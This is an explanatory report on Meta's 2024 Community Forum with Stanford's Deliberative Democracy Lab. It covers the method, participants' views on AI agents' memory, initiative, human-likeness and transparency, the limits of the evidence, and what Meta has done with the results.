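# Meta's 2024 Community Forum on how AI agents should behave

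## What was the forum, and how was it run?

In October 2024, Meta asked 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how AI agents should behave. The participants met online in small groups, asked experts questions, and answered a survey before and after the discussions. Meta calls this kind of consultation a Community Forum. Meta ran it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which supplied the method and the discussion software and published the results in April 2025.

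Two questions guided the discussion. The first was how agents should offer users proactive, personalized experiences. A proactive agent takes the initiative, for instance by making an unrequested suggestion, and a personalized one adapts its answers or actions to information about the user. The second question was how agents and users should interact, including how humanlike an agent's manner should be. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (April 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI that responds to written or spoken prompts by performing actions for the user or on the user's behalf. This definition includes both an assistant that sets a reminder and one that writes to a friend in the user's name.

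### Deliberative Polling, step by step

An ordinary opinion poll records what people think when the pollster reaches them, and they may have given very little thought to a subject as new as AI agents. James Fishkin, the political scientist who leads the Stanford lab, introduced Deliberative Polling in the 1990s to estimate what a population would think if its members could weigh an issue with balanced information, a mixed group to talk to and experts to question. The lab ran more than fifty such polls in person between 1990 and 2017, including one on energy policy in Texas and one on a constitutional change in Mongolia. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper that uses the polls as a yardstick for AI influence on opinion, puts the total to date at more than 150.

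The method starts with a survey of a sample meant to mirror the population, taken before respondents see any briefing material. In Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, respondents gave most of their opinions on a scale from 0 to 10, with a separate option for having no opinion (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, *Beyond Polarization*, 2026).

Participants then receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. The lab uses "proposal" to mean a statement of what should be done, which people discuss and then rate. An example would be that an agent should ask a clarifying question before it answers.

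The organizers then assign participants to small groups at random. At an in-person poll, each group has a moderator trained to keep personal opinions out of the discussion. The 2024 forum took place on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which uses software instead of a human moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it works. A participant who wants to speak clicks a button and joins a queue that everyone can see. Each turn lasts 45 seconds by default. If the whole group is silent for 20 seconds, or one person for about three minutes, the software displays a nudge to speak. Some nudges mention the briefing argument the group has discussed least. Any participant can propose moving on, and the group does so if more than half of those who respond agree. If the group never votes to move on, the software ends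 the item once it has run 20% over its time. Nobody asks the group to agree on the proposals.

In the usual format, each group spends the last fifteen minutes of a session writing questions for the experts. Each participant may submit one. The group ranks the questions, suggests improvements, and picks two to send to a plenary session, where a panel answers questions from all the groups. The lab added an AI tool that merges the groups' questions into a single list in April 2025, too late for this forum. The panel can also correct false claims made in the small groups, since the software does not check facts and the lab's guidelines tell human moderators not to correct them. After the last plenary, participants take the survey again.

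Meta describes the platform as "AI-moderated" on its page about the Community Forum programme. Most of the moderation consists of timers, a queue and polls, rather than a chatbot chairing the discussion. AI produces the live transcripts, tracks which arguments have come up, and flags possible abuse to human supervisors, who decide how to respond.

The lack of a human moderator seems to do little harm. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform and so have an interest in its success, cite a randomized trial in Finland by Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues. Opinions there shifted by similar amounts whether people met in person with a moderator, by video with a moderator, or on the platform without one. A trial in Nepal, which used an audio-only version and had more technical difficulties, had mostly similar results. The Nepal trial is more relevant to this forum, which had to work in Nigeria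 and India.

### The 2024 design

The organizers recruited five national samples separately, and participants deliberated only with people from their own country. The lab asks readers to treat the forum as five independent deliberations. The languages were English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a research brief from CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab. So Nigerians and South Africans presumably deliberated in English, even if they speak another language at home.

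Participants in all five samples considered nineteen proposals. Some were about whether an agent should remember a user's past behavior and preferences by default or only after asking. Others concerned what an agent should disclose about the tasks it carries out, whether it should respond to a user's emotional cues, and whether it should help with the user's relationships with other people. Before discussing the proposals, participants received background material and a list of pros and cons.

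A control group of 1,033 people answered both surveys but did not take part in any discussion. Comparing them with the 887 participants helps separate the effect of deliberating from changes that would have happened anyway.

Gelauff and colleagues list three sessions for the 2024 forum, with three hours of scheduled small-group time for a typical participant. According to the platform's records, participants spent a total of 1,851 hours in the rooms. That is about two hours each, so a fair number must have missed a session, arrived late, left early or been in groups that finished early. Scheduled room time came to 178 hours, which implies an average of a little over ten people per room. Meta's figure of eight to ten people per group is for the programme in general.

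Participants had only three hours for nineteen proposals. If each session set aside the platform's usual fifteen minutes for writing questions and five for instructions, about two hours remained, or a little over six minutes per proposal, enough for eight people to take one full turn each. Participants in the 2023 forum had even less time per proposal, with 3.8 hours for 38 proposals.

Meta describes only its general recruitment practice. It works with the Stanford lab and polling firms to find a representative sample in each country, and it helps participants with technology, an internet connection and childcare where they need it. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail for the 2023 forum. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in four countries, of whom 5,476 expressed interest in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974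 of these to deliberate and put the other 1,502 in the control group. Fewer than half of those invited (1,545) completed the process, as did 1,108 of the controls.

The sources differ on whom the 2024 samples were meant to represent. CDDRL describes them as samples of each country's general population, while Meta's page on the event, *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, describes the feedback as coming from "Meta's users". The two populations overlap heavily in some of these countries, but they are not the same.

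It also matters who wrote the briefing, because the software keeps its arguments on the screen. Meta generally develops the materials with the Stanford lab and other outside experts. For the 2023 forum, an advisory committee vetted them and provided many of the panelists. Meta also sets the agenda, looking for significant topics that pose hard trade-offs and affect a whole category of decisions rather than a single product. So participants were free to choose their questions for the experts and reach their own conclusions, but Meta, which builds the agents, had a large part in choosing what they discussed.

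### Meta's earlier forums, and why it held this one

Meta began the series in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation, which involved 257 people in Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. That December, it held its first forum with the Stanford lab, on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's term for shared virtual-reality spaces. More than 6,300 people in 32 countries deliberated in 19 languages. The first forum on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) came in October 2023, when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed what principles should guide chatbots. When Meta released those results in April 2024, its governance director promised another round in several more countries (Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*), which became the October 2024 forum. Meta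 has since held two more forums, both in India and the United States in November 2025, one on AI agents across the industry and one on wearable devices.

Meta held the 2024 round partly to get public input into AI development from the Global South as well as the Global North, according to the press release on the results (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Both of the 2022 forums had already included people outside rich countries, and Brazil had taken part in 2023. But Meta had not yet used these forums to consult anyone in Africa or Asia about generative AI.

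The other reason was that Meta wanted views on specific trade-offs between value and risk, especially in personalization and human-likeness. An agent that remembers more can be more useful, but it also holds more data about its user. The 2023 participants had dealt with foundational principles, such as whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. The technology had also changed since 2023, when the discussion was about chatbots that write text. Users had begun to try agents that act on their behalf and tools that generate images, video and audio.

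### Which forum, and how many people?

Published accounts count Meta's forums differently. Stanford calls the 2024 event the third Meta Community Forum and the second on generative AI. Both numbers are correct if we exclude the climate pilot, in which the Stanford lab was not Meta's partner. The news site Democracy Technologies includes the pilot, so it counts the 2023 event as Meta's third forum and its second with Stanford, which would make the 2024 event Meta's fourth.

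Sources differ more on the number of participants. The press release gives "roughly 1,000 people", and Meta (2025) repeats the figure as "approximately 1,000" in its human rights report for 2024. Stanford's results page gives "nearly 900", and Meta's page on the forum gives the exact sample, 887. The figure of 1,000 looks like generous rounding. It is also close to the size of the control group, but those 1,033 people did not take part in the discussions.

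A third figure, 911, appears in the platform's records. Gelauff and colleagues count everyone assigned to at least one room, but the lab's published samples generally include only people who completed both surveys. That would account for the difference of 24 people.

The lab also gave its reports on the 2023 and 2024 forums the same title, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The April 2024 report covers the 2023 forum on chatbots, which had participants from four countries. The April 2025 report covers the 2024 forum on AI agents, which had participants from five.

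## How did participants want AI agents to behave?

Most participants wanted agents that learn about their users and take some initiative, provided users can see what the agent is doing and have a say in it. They were less willing to accept an agent that acts without telling its user, or one that helps with a relationship without the other person knowing. The countries differed mainly in enthusiasm, which was usually highest in Nigeria and lowest in South Africa.

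Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could support two competing proposals, and many did. In its report on a later forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) sorts ratings into "oppose", "in the middle" and "support". If the lab did the same in 2024, its support figures count mild and strong supporters equally.

Four conference papers from May 2025 give results by country. Their abstracts do not name Meta, but the countries and proposals match those in Meta's forum. *The Evolving Landscape of Election Polls*, the conference programme of the World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR), also lists a session on deliberation about AI in these five countries, chaired by Alice Siu, a co-author of Stanford's April 2025 report.

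### Memory

An agent that remembers earlier conversations can skip questions the user has already answered. The forum's proposals included having the agent remember past behavior and preferences by default, having it ask the user for permission once, and letting users select what it remembers and update those settings later. According to CDDRL, participants liked the proposals that gave users an active choice more than the default or the single request. One plausible reason is that a user who agrees on the first day doesn't yet know what the agent will learn.

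Even so, memory by default had considerable support. Tsoi reports in *Comparing African Voices on AI* that, after deliberation, support was highest among Nigerians, at 82.8%, and lowest among South Africans, at 58.1%. If this ranking covers all five countries, as the wording suggests, a majority supported default memory in each.

Even more Nigerian participants, 90.9%, supported letting users select and update what the agent remembers. The two Nigerian figures add up to 173.7%, so at least 73.7% of these participants must have supported both proposals. The proposals are compatible, since an agent can remember by default and still let users change what it remembers.

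The official summaries differ slightly on memory. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's press release said participants supported it "especially if" transparency and user controls are in place, while Meta wrote "as long as". The lab's wording implies that participants would support memory to some degree without these safeguards, whereas Meta's makes the safeguards a condition of support. The figures for default memory fit the lab's wording better, but they aren't conclusive, because some people who accepted the default may have assumed they could switch it off.

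In India, the proposal to let users select and update their settings gained more support than any other. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports an increase of 17.9%, presumably in percentage points, as in the lab's own tables. Serban counts 271 Indians who completed the survey after deliberating, so this is a net gain of nearly fifty people.

### Personalization and initiative

Participants wanted an agent to remind users that it can personalize its answers. Without a reminder, a user may not realize that a restaurant recommendation reflects something they told the agent last month. Participants also wanted users to learn about AI before using it.

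Participants also liked the idea of explanations during use. Tsoi describes two proposals on user education, one about personalized responses and one about how agents use data. Both had more than 80% support after deliberation. Among Nigerians, 92.9% wanted agents to explain in real time how they use data. In *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia*, Yadav reports that support for having agents provide educational resources rose there between the surveys.

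Participants favored an agent that asks clarifying questions before answering. For example, it might ask a user for a budget before suggesting a travel plan. These questions take time, but they let the agent tailor its answer to the user without guessing or consulting a stored history.

A clarifying question is also about the mildest form of initiative an agent can take, since the user has already asked for something. An unprompted suggestion is more intrusive. Serban found that support among Indian participants for agents that nudge their users grew significantly, and across the forum, fewer people agreed after deliberating that more proactive agents are intrusive. Participants most clearly endorsed questions that follow a request, though.

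Participants were also more supportive of agents that adapt to a user's culture or region than of agents that give everyone standardized answers. Support for this tailoring rose in Saudi Arabia, and Hernandez Marquez's *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey* describes significant support for it among participants in Turkey.

Regional tailoring requires less personal information than personal memory does. An agent can adapt to Turkey knowing only that its user is Turkish, but it needs information about a particular person there to adapt to them. Support for regional tailoring therefore doesn't establish support for personal memory, even though both are called "personalization".

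### Acting for the user

Participants saw the appeal of an agent that completes tasks on its own. In Nigeria, 92% agreed that this would save users time, and Turkish participants generally supported it for the same reason even before they deliberated. South Africans were less enthusiastic.

The Nigerian figure measures belief in a benefit, and people can hold that belief while still wanting limits on what the agent does, as participants did. According to CDDRL, they were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously when users cannot see what the agent is doing, and they preferred agents that are open about the tasks they complete. In India, support for autonomy without assured transparency fell after deliberation.

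Transparency of this kind is a weaker requirement than permission. An agent that buys a train ticket and then reports the purchase has been transparent, but its user had no chance to stop the purchase. CDDRL also lists consent among the things most participants valued and says they wanted control over their interactions with agents, which suggests many would want a say before the purchase. This doesn't establish which tasks are serious enough to require consent, and an agent that asked before every small step would lose most of the time savings that made autonomy attractive.

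### Human-likeness

According to the press release, participants were "in favor of human-like AI agents" that can pick up on a user's feelings and react to them. They preferred, though, that the agent tell users when it picks up on certain emotional cues and responds in a humanlike way, according to CDDRL's account.

Tsoi's results also suggest that this condition matters. Nigerians were the most supportive of agents that respond to emotional cues, especially when the user knows about it (88.5%). South Africans were the least supportive. The press release mentions transparency in a separate line about participants' preferences across all topics, so a reader who sees only the line on human-likeness would think participants had endorsed something broader than they did.

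The line also uses "human-like" broadly. An agent can respond to an emotional cue, for example by answering a frustrated message more patiently, without having a human name, claiming to have feelings, or offering itself as a friend. Approval of the patient answer is therefore weak evidence that people want those other traits.

Participants may have wanted an agent that takes account of their mood while it helps them, but had more doubts about one that keeps them company. Before deliberating, Indian participants were most excited about using AI to gather information and least excited about using it for social interaction. Afterwards, they were still more cautious about humanlike interaction and relationships than about personalization. Across the forum, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI declined.

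Saying that "participants were in favor" also omits the differences between countries. Nigerian participants were enthusiastic, while support was lowest in South Africa. Meta's summary of the forum reports only on personalization and localization, not on human-likeness.

### Relationships with other people

Participants found an agent's help with real-life relationships more acceptable when the other person knew about it. For example, an agent might suggest how to answer an angry message from a sister, or write the reply itself.

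Opinion in Turkey was mixed before the discussions, and support for help without the other person's knowledge fell slightly afterward. Support also fell in Saudi Arabia, where Yadav singles out agents' role in personal relationships as an area of significant change. Indian participants were also cautious about such help.

The other proposals mostly concern what an agent owes its user, but here the information is for someone who may never have chosen to deal with an AI. A settings page doesn't help the sister, because only the user can open it. Participants seem to have recognized that her interests count too, even when secrecy would suit the user better. A rule based on this preference would still have to specify who tells her, and whether helping to choose a few words requires the same disclosure as writing the whole message.

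### What changed between the surveys

In both surveys, participants answered three questions about whether AI has a positive impact on their everyday life, their work environment and their personal life. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab combined the answers into a single measure. The table gives the percentage of participants who saw a positive impact.

| Country | Before | After | Change, in percentage points |
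|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 | +11.5 |
| Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 | +11.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 | +8.4 |
| India | 71.3 | 83.1 | +11.7 |
| South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 | +1.1 |

(India's change is 0.1 points smaller than the other two figures imply, presumably because of rounding.)

Four of the countries became considerably more positive after the discussions, while South Africa rose by only 1.1 points. If the 616 participants from outside India were spread evenly over the other four countries, about 154 were in South Africa, and that rise would represent fewer than two people. South Africans were already the least positive before the discussions, and the gap between them and the next-lowest country, India, grew from 8.6 points to 19.3.

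The measure covers AI in general, so it can't show which kinds of agent people came to like. Turkish and Saudi participants became more positive about AI while their support for undisclosed help with relationships fell. Indian participants also became more positive about AI, but less willing to accept autonomy without transparency. Participants evidently did not become more favorable to every use of AI, which might have been a concern because a technology company organized the event.

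More participants also came to agree that AI agents make companies more efficient and help people become more creative. But doubt that agents help with loneliness grew, against the general trend toward optimism.

More participants reported having used AI in the second survey than in the first. In Turkey, the proportion rose from nearly 70% to 84%. CDDRL takes the increase as evidence that participants wanted to learn more about AI for themselves, and their stated interest in AI also rose. But some of the increase may have come from people learning at the forum what counts as generative AI and realizing they had already used it. A comparison with the control group is needed to tell whether the discussions caused these changes.

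Participants also answered more factual questions about AI correctly after deliberating, with a notable improvement in India. They still had difficulty with technical points such as hallucination, the tendency of AI models to generate false or nonsensical output. This gap matters most for the proposals on autonomous tasks. Someone who doesn't know that an agent can invent facts may see little risk in letting it work alone, and may then rate the proposal by how much time it saves.

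### Differences between countries and groups

Nigerians strongly supported default memory, user-set memory and real-time explanations of data use. Because they favored both autonomy and controls, some of the difference between them and South Africans may reflect a greater readiness among Nigerians to agree with survey statements of any kind. How people within one country rank the proposals is probably a safer guide to what they want than a comparison of percentages between countries. By that standard, Nigerians preferred user-set memory to default memory.

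The sources disagree somewhat about gender. CDDRL reports that gender did not significantly or consistently influence how participants rated the proposals, and Serban found no gender difference in India. But Hernandez Marquez, another co-author of the April 2025 report, found that Turkish men consistently supported proposals on personalization, transparency and interaction more than women did, including proposals for agents that remember past behavior and agents that prompt the user. Yadav describes a similar pattern in Saudi Arabia.

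Both accounts could be right if men and women differed in two countries but not across the forum, or if the differences were too small to be statistically significant in samples of this size. The Turkish and Saudi men were also more supportive of transparency, so the results don't suggest that they wanted agents with fewer safeguards. They may have given higher ratings overall. In India, opinions differed significantly by age.

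## How far do the results show what the public wants?

The results show fairly well what 887 people thought about AI agents after a few hours of briefing, questions and discussion. They are weaker evidence of what the public in the five countries would think, and weaker still for the Global South as a whole. Meta also helped choose the questions participants answered.

### What the control group adds

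People's answers can change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the event. A popular new AI product might come out, or someone might think harder about a question the second time they see it. These things could affect the control group too, since its members answered both surveys. The effect of taking part is therefore the change among participants minus the change in the control group:

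effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Here is an example with invented numbers, showing support for some proposal:

| Invented example | Before | After | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 60% | 75% | +15 |
| Control group | 58% | 63% | +5 |

Taking part accounts for 10 points of the 15-point change, and the other 5 would probably have happened without it. The groups started two points apart, but that doesn't matter much because the calculation compares their changes rather than their levels.

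The published figures on views of AI's positive impact cover changes among participants only. In Turkey the figure rose by 11.8 points, but that equals the event's effect only if the Turkish control group's views did not change.

In Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, Goyal and colleagues found that even the control group's opinions drew closer together by the second survey, though nobody had briefed its members or asked them to discuss anything. A researcher who looked only at participants could mistake that kind of convergence for the result of discussion. But participants also changed places with one another more than controls did. Goyal and colleagues ranked respondents from least to most supportive on each question in both surveys, and the two rankings matched less closely among participants than among controls on 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Some skeptics ended up more supportive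 than former supporters, so participants weren't simply drifting in the same direction.

The calculation assumes that participants would have changed as much as controls if they had not taken part. Random assignment, which Goyal and colleagues say the earlier forums used, makes this reasonable at the start. But people are more likely to drop out afterwards if they are assigned to an event that takes hours than if they only have to complete two surveys. In 2023, 39% of the people invited to deliberate completed the process, compared with 74% of the control group. If those who stayed were keener on AI, they might have tried new tools between the surveys even without the forum.

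CDDRL reports that the 2024 participants and controls were similar in demographic traits and attitudes toward AI. This makes the comparison more credible, though the groups could still differ in traits that nobody measured, such as patience with long video calls.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran such a check for a November 2025 forum about wearable devices. It compared 319 American participants with their controls and found nearly identical average ages, 48.5 and 48.7. Before the event, the two groups differed significantly on two proposals about letting an AI assistant decide how people use AI glasses, with controls rating them almost 0.8 points higher. The survey had more than two dozen proposals, so chance alone could easily produce one or two such differences.

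### What moved people, and for how long?

In the April 2025 report, Chang and colleagues write that the control group's main purpose is to demonstrate that changes after deliberation result from the event. Even if it demonstrates this, it can't identify which part of the event was responsible, because the controls had no briefing, experts or discussion, and the comparison gives the combined effect of all three. People who only read the pros and cons at home might have changed their views just as much. To test this, the organizers would need another group that received only the briefing.

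There is some evidence that discussion matters. Goyal and colleagues also studied a 2021 event with 617 participants from American colleges, in 116 groups, and used a language model to classify 6,232 of their statements. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward it, especially when speakers justified their views. Even members who had not spoken on the topic tended to move. New arguments made no comparable difference. This evidence is observational, though, so the briefing may have persuaded the speakers before they spoke. Gelauff and colleagues describe separating the causes of opinion shifts as a challenge for future work.

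Meta's sponsorship might also affect the results. Participants who come to trust Meta more because it asked for their opinion may be more willing to let its agents remember things. Kim, Dale and Tsoir use data from the 2023 forum to study how taking part affects trust. Earlier research on deliberative events had found mixed results on this question.

The two surveys also can't show how long a change in opinion lasts, because participants answered the second one at the end of the event, with the arguments fresh in their minds. Someone who favored choosing what an agent remembers might still accept an app's default six months later if they are in a hurry. A third survey would help show whether the opinion had lasted, but not whether people act on it.

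### Which public?

The sample has to resemble the population it is meant to represent. Balance between participants and controls doesn't establish this, because both groups could be unusual in the same way. For example, both could consist mostly of city dwellers.

CDDRL calls the five samples representative of each country's general population, but it specifically reports only that the sample was representative on gender and that participants "varied" in age, education and urbanicity. A sample can vary in education and still contain far too many graduates. CDDRL also notes that large majorities of participants had used AI before the forum. This may have been true of the general population in some of these countries, but the forum may also have attracted people who were already interested in AI.

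Another Deliberative Poll in Nigeria, on antimicrobial resistance (the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them), shows how hard it can be to recruit a representative sample. The polling firm chose participants by address and contacted them in person and by phone, which takes more time and money than other methods. Even so, according to The Trinity Challenge's *Deliberative Polling on AMR Country Report Nigeria* (2026), 97.8% of the 210 participants were urban and 74.2% had at least some tertiary education, both higher shares than in the general population. Meta's Nigerian sample may have been more or less representative than this one. Analysts can correct a known imbalance by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but they can't do this for traits they haven't measured.

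Small samples also bring sampling error. If South Africa had about 154 participants, the margin of error on its 58.1% support for memory by default would be about eight points, even with perfect random sampling. Support in the population could range from a bare majority to about two-thirds. Nigeria's 82.8% would clearly be a majority under the same assumptions.

Pooling the countries would give a bigger sample, but not one that represents the Global South. India has more than three times as many people as the other four countries combined, but only 271 of the 887 participants (31%) came from India. A simple average would greatly underweight Indians and hide how differently South Africans responded. The organizers also chose the five countries rather than drawing them at random, and none is in Latin America, East Asia or Southeast Asia. The forum included people from the Global South, as Meta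 intended, but its results don't show that the Global South as a whole wants agents with memory.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's results page for the 2024 forum, *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, lists an article about the 2023 forum as media coverage. The article, published by Social Media Today in April 2025, is about what people think of AI chatbots as romantic partners. It describes 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which matches the 2023 forum. Its findings, including broad support for restrictions meant to keep users from forming romantic relationships with bots, are therefore not evidence of what Indians or Nigerians think. The two forums are easy to confuse because the article appeared in the same month as the 2024 results and Stanford's two reports have the same title.

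### Who chose the questions?

Participants could reject a proposal by giving it a low rating, but they couldn't add one to the survey. Whoever writes the proposals therefore has a lot of influence. According to Democracy Technologies, whose reporter observed some of the sessions, Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics for the 2023 forum with the Stanford team. Under Meta's published criteria, a topic should be significant, difficult and broad.

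These criteria make sense for a discussion, since there is little point in spending hours on a question with an obvious answer. But a forum on broad topics is unlikely to consider whether the company should launch a particular agent, and a practice that nearly everyone dislikes might be left out because it doesn't count as difficult.

The first 2024 question, on how agents should provide proactive, personalized experiences, was also based on the assumption that they should provide them. Participants who wanted an agent that forgets everything could oppose each of the memory proposals. A participant who cared most about whether a company may use an agent's memory to sell advertising could raise this in the discussion, but their opinion would not appear in the ratings unless one of the nineteen proposals covered the issue.

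Canning Malkin, an independent researcher who has worked on agenda-setting in citizens' assemblies, made a similar criticism in Democracy Technologies' report on the 2023 forum. Malkin argued that governments rarely approach deliberation neutrally, and that they limit its scope before anyone selects the experts or participants. Democracy Technologies added that private companies complicate the problem because they are not accountable to the public in the way governments are. The reporter also found that some participants were confused about why Meta was consulting them.

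Meta and Stanford cite two more safeguards besides the outside experts and the two-sided briefing. Stanford rather than Meta publishes the final report, and Meta supports a group of independent researchers who evaluate the data. Together, these safeguards protect against a slanted briefing or a buried result, but they do less about the choice of topics. An expert who checks whether the arguments about default memory are balanced may have no chance to ask why the forum is about memory.

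Some of the results are reassuring because they go against Meta's commercial interests. Meta sells AI glasses, and the 2025 forum on wearables asked American participants about a version that constantly processes its surroundings and decides when to record. Opposition rose from 54.7% before deliberation to 72.7% afterward, so if the event had been designed to win approval for this most ambitious version, it would have failed. However, 20% of these participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, which is not a negligible minority for software that its designers intend to be neutral.

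### The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025

A year after the 2024 forum, the Stanford lab asked people in India and the United States how companies should develop and deploy AI agents. This time six companies collaborated: Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people took part. Outside organizations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, vetted the briefing materials, and some supplied experts for the panels. With six companies involved, the agenda should depend less on any one firm's product plans, although all six have an interest in people using agents.

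Participants favored agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent came with privacy safeguards or user controls, such as needing the user's approval before finalizing an action. They also consistently wanted to know when they were interacting with an agent, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardized ones. They wanted the agent to ask users about their culture rather than infer it from their location or language.

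Stanford and Meta summarize these preferences without percentages, so "favored" could mean 55% or 90%. The Collective Intelligence Project measured one of them in a separate survey, which asked more than a thousand people how AI should behave in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten preferred an AI that asks permission before acting, even if this makes it slower. These findings fed into the Industry-Wide Forum, so they aren't fully independent support for its results.

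The 2025 findings fit well with those of 2024, including for India. People wanted an agent to ask about culture instead of guessing, much as Indians in 2024 gave the most support to letting users choose what an agent remembers. In both cases, people accepted an agent that adapts to them but wanted to decide what it adapts to.

The 2024 results left unclear whether people who wanted transparency, as Serban found Indians did, also wanted a say before the agent acts. The 2025 results on autonomy help answer this, because approval before the action was one of the safeguards that made people more open to risky tasks. But the published summaries combine the two countries on this point, so Indians may have felt more or less strongly about it than Americans.

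Participants in both countries preferred tailored agents, even though Americans are much less enthusiastic about AI than Indians. After deliberating, 47.2% of American participants in the 2025 wearables forum thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 83.1% of Indian participants in 2024.

The 2025 forum was not a strict replication, because it asked different questions and agents had improved in the meantime. The same lab also used the same method both times, so if reading a list of pros and cons makes people favor a compromise, such as autonomy with safeguards, it could have done so in both years. But Indian participants in both years supported personalization and favored giving users a say in it, which makes it less likely that the 2024 Indian results were due to chance in who took part.

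## What did Meta promise to do with the results, and what has it done?

Meta promised to explain how it acts on the results, but it never promised to adopt what participants favored. Since the 2024 forum, it has given its AI assistant a memory in some countries, and it now uses people's AI conversations to choose the content and ads they see. Meta hasn't publicly linked any product decision to the forum, and no public document shows that the forum influenced these two.

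### The four commitments

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced four changes to the programme along with the results in April 2025:

- Meta would share more about how it acts on forum results, on its Transparency Center website, and update the information throughout the year.
- The lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and Meta's response.
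- Meta's AI experts, who had already begun working with the lab, would research how AI could support deliberation.
- Meta would support independent researchers from around the world, who would evaluate the forum data and publish papers. An academic conference would follow later in 2025.

Only the promise of disclosure directly concerns what Meta does with the results. Meta and the lab could keep the other three promises even if Meta ignored everything participants said.

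There is more evidence for the research on AI support than for the other commitments. The lab had said this research would include ways to help participants and experts engage with each other in plenary sessions. Its AI tool for merging the groups' questions fits this description. Gelauff and colleagues report that organizers can put the merged questions to the experts minutes after the small groups finish. The 2024 forum used 133 rooms across three sessions and five countries, an average of about nine per country in each session. If each room picked two questions, a panel would have had about eighteen to answer, many of them probably similar. But Gelauff and colleagues don't mention Meta's experts when they describe the tool, so the lab may have developed it without them.

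Researchers have also published work based on forum data, though it isn't clear that any of it came from the independent group. Goyal and colleagues published one example, but most of them work at Stanford, and one helped build the discussion platform. The four conference papers on the 2024 results date from only a month after the announcement, and one of their authors also co-wrote Stanford's official report.

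Meta's pages on the programme don't mention the participant calls or the conference. Meta could easily have held the calls without publicizing them, so the omission is weak evidence that they didn't happen. A conference would normally produce more public records, such as a schedule or a list of papers.

### What Meta has disclosed about the 2024 forum

Meta updated its page on the 2024 forum in March 2026, almost a year after promising more disclosure. The page repeats the findings that participants supported agents that have memory, ask clarifying questions and are tailored by region. It doesn't name any feature that Meta launched, changed or dropped in response.

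Meta connects the findings to "personal superintelligence", its term for a future, highly capable AI that serves each person's own goals. It calls the consultation an important step toward understanding people's views as it works toward this technology. But participants discussed agents that remember preferences or ask about a travel budget, and their approval of those agents is weak evidence about whether they want superintelligence.

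Meta updated the overview page for the whole programme more recently, adding the forum on wearable devices between March and June 2026 but no new example of a forum's impact. Meta still promises on the page to report periodically on how each forum affects its decisions. The entry for the 2024 forum gives only the date, countries, sample size and guiding questions.

Meta's *Human rights report*, published in August 2026 and covering 2025, has one sentence on the forums, in which Meta writes that consultations, including Community Forums on AI agents, informed its work on responsible AI. The sentence links to the page for the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum rather than the 2024 forum, and Meta doesn't name a product decision in the sentence or on that page.

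Meta has kept its promise to update the website, but it hasn't yet disclosed how it acted on the 2024 results. Meta says that forums often address long-term questions and that the public's input can influence several decisions over time. A team might have used the results without Meta announcing it, but nobody outside the company can check.

### What Meta claims for earlier forums

Meta has been more specific about how it used the results of its 2023 forum on chatbots. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says participants' preference for transparency guided features such as user notifications. It also says the findings informed its strategy on chatbot memory and helped a team of designers and product experts choose "a more neutral user experience" as the default for AI agents.

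These claims are hard to test. Meta names areas of product design but doesn't identify a particular notification, for example, or explain what the team would have chosen without the forum.

Participants in 2024 favored agents that respond to emotional cues. Meta doesn't define "neutral", but if it means less humanlike, this result could be a reason to reconsider the neutral default. Meta's 2024 summary leaves out human-likeness, though it may have done so just to keep the summary short. Meta says it will consider the 2023 feedback together with input from later forums, but it hasn't explained how it weighed the two in this case.

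Meta's most specific claim is about its 2022 forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse. Meta says that forum "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection for public virtual worlds, to the tools it offers creators on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. Because Meta names a feature, outsiders can at least check that it exists.

It is harder to check how much the 2022 forum influenced mute assist. Meta says the forum focused on closed virtual spaces, while mute assist is for public ones. Participants' views on closed spaces could still have persuaded Meta to build the tool, but Meta doesn't explain the connection, and its page on the forum doesn't mention mute assist. Meta's claim is therefore good evidence that it credits the forum with a product change, but weaker evidence that the change wouldn't have happened without the forum.

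### Memory in Meta AI

Meta began giving its assistant, Meta AI, a memory at the end of 2024, shortly after the forum. In January 2025 it released the feature more widely in the United States and Canada, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). Stanford didn't publish the forum results until April.

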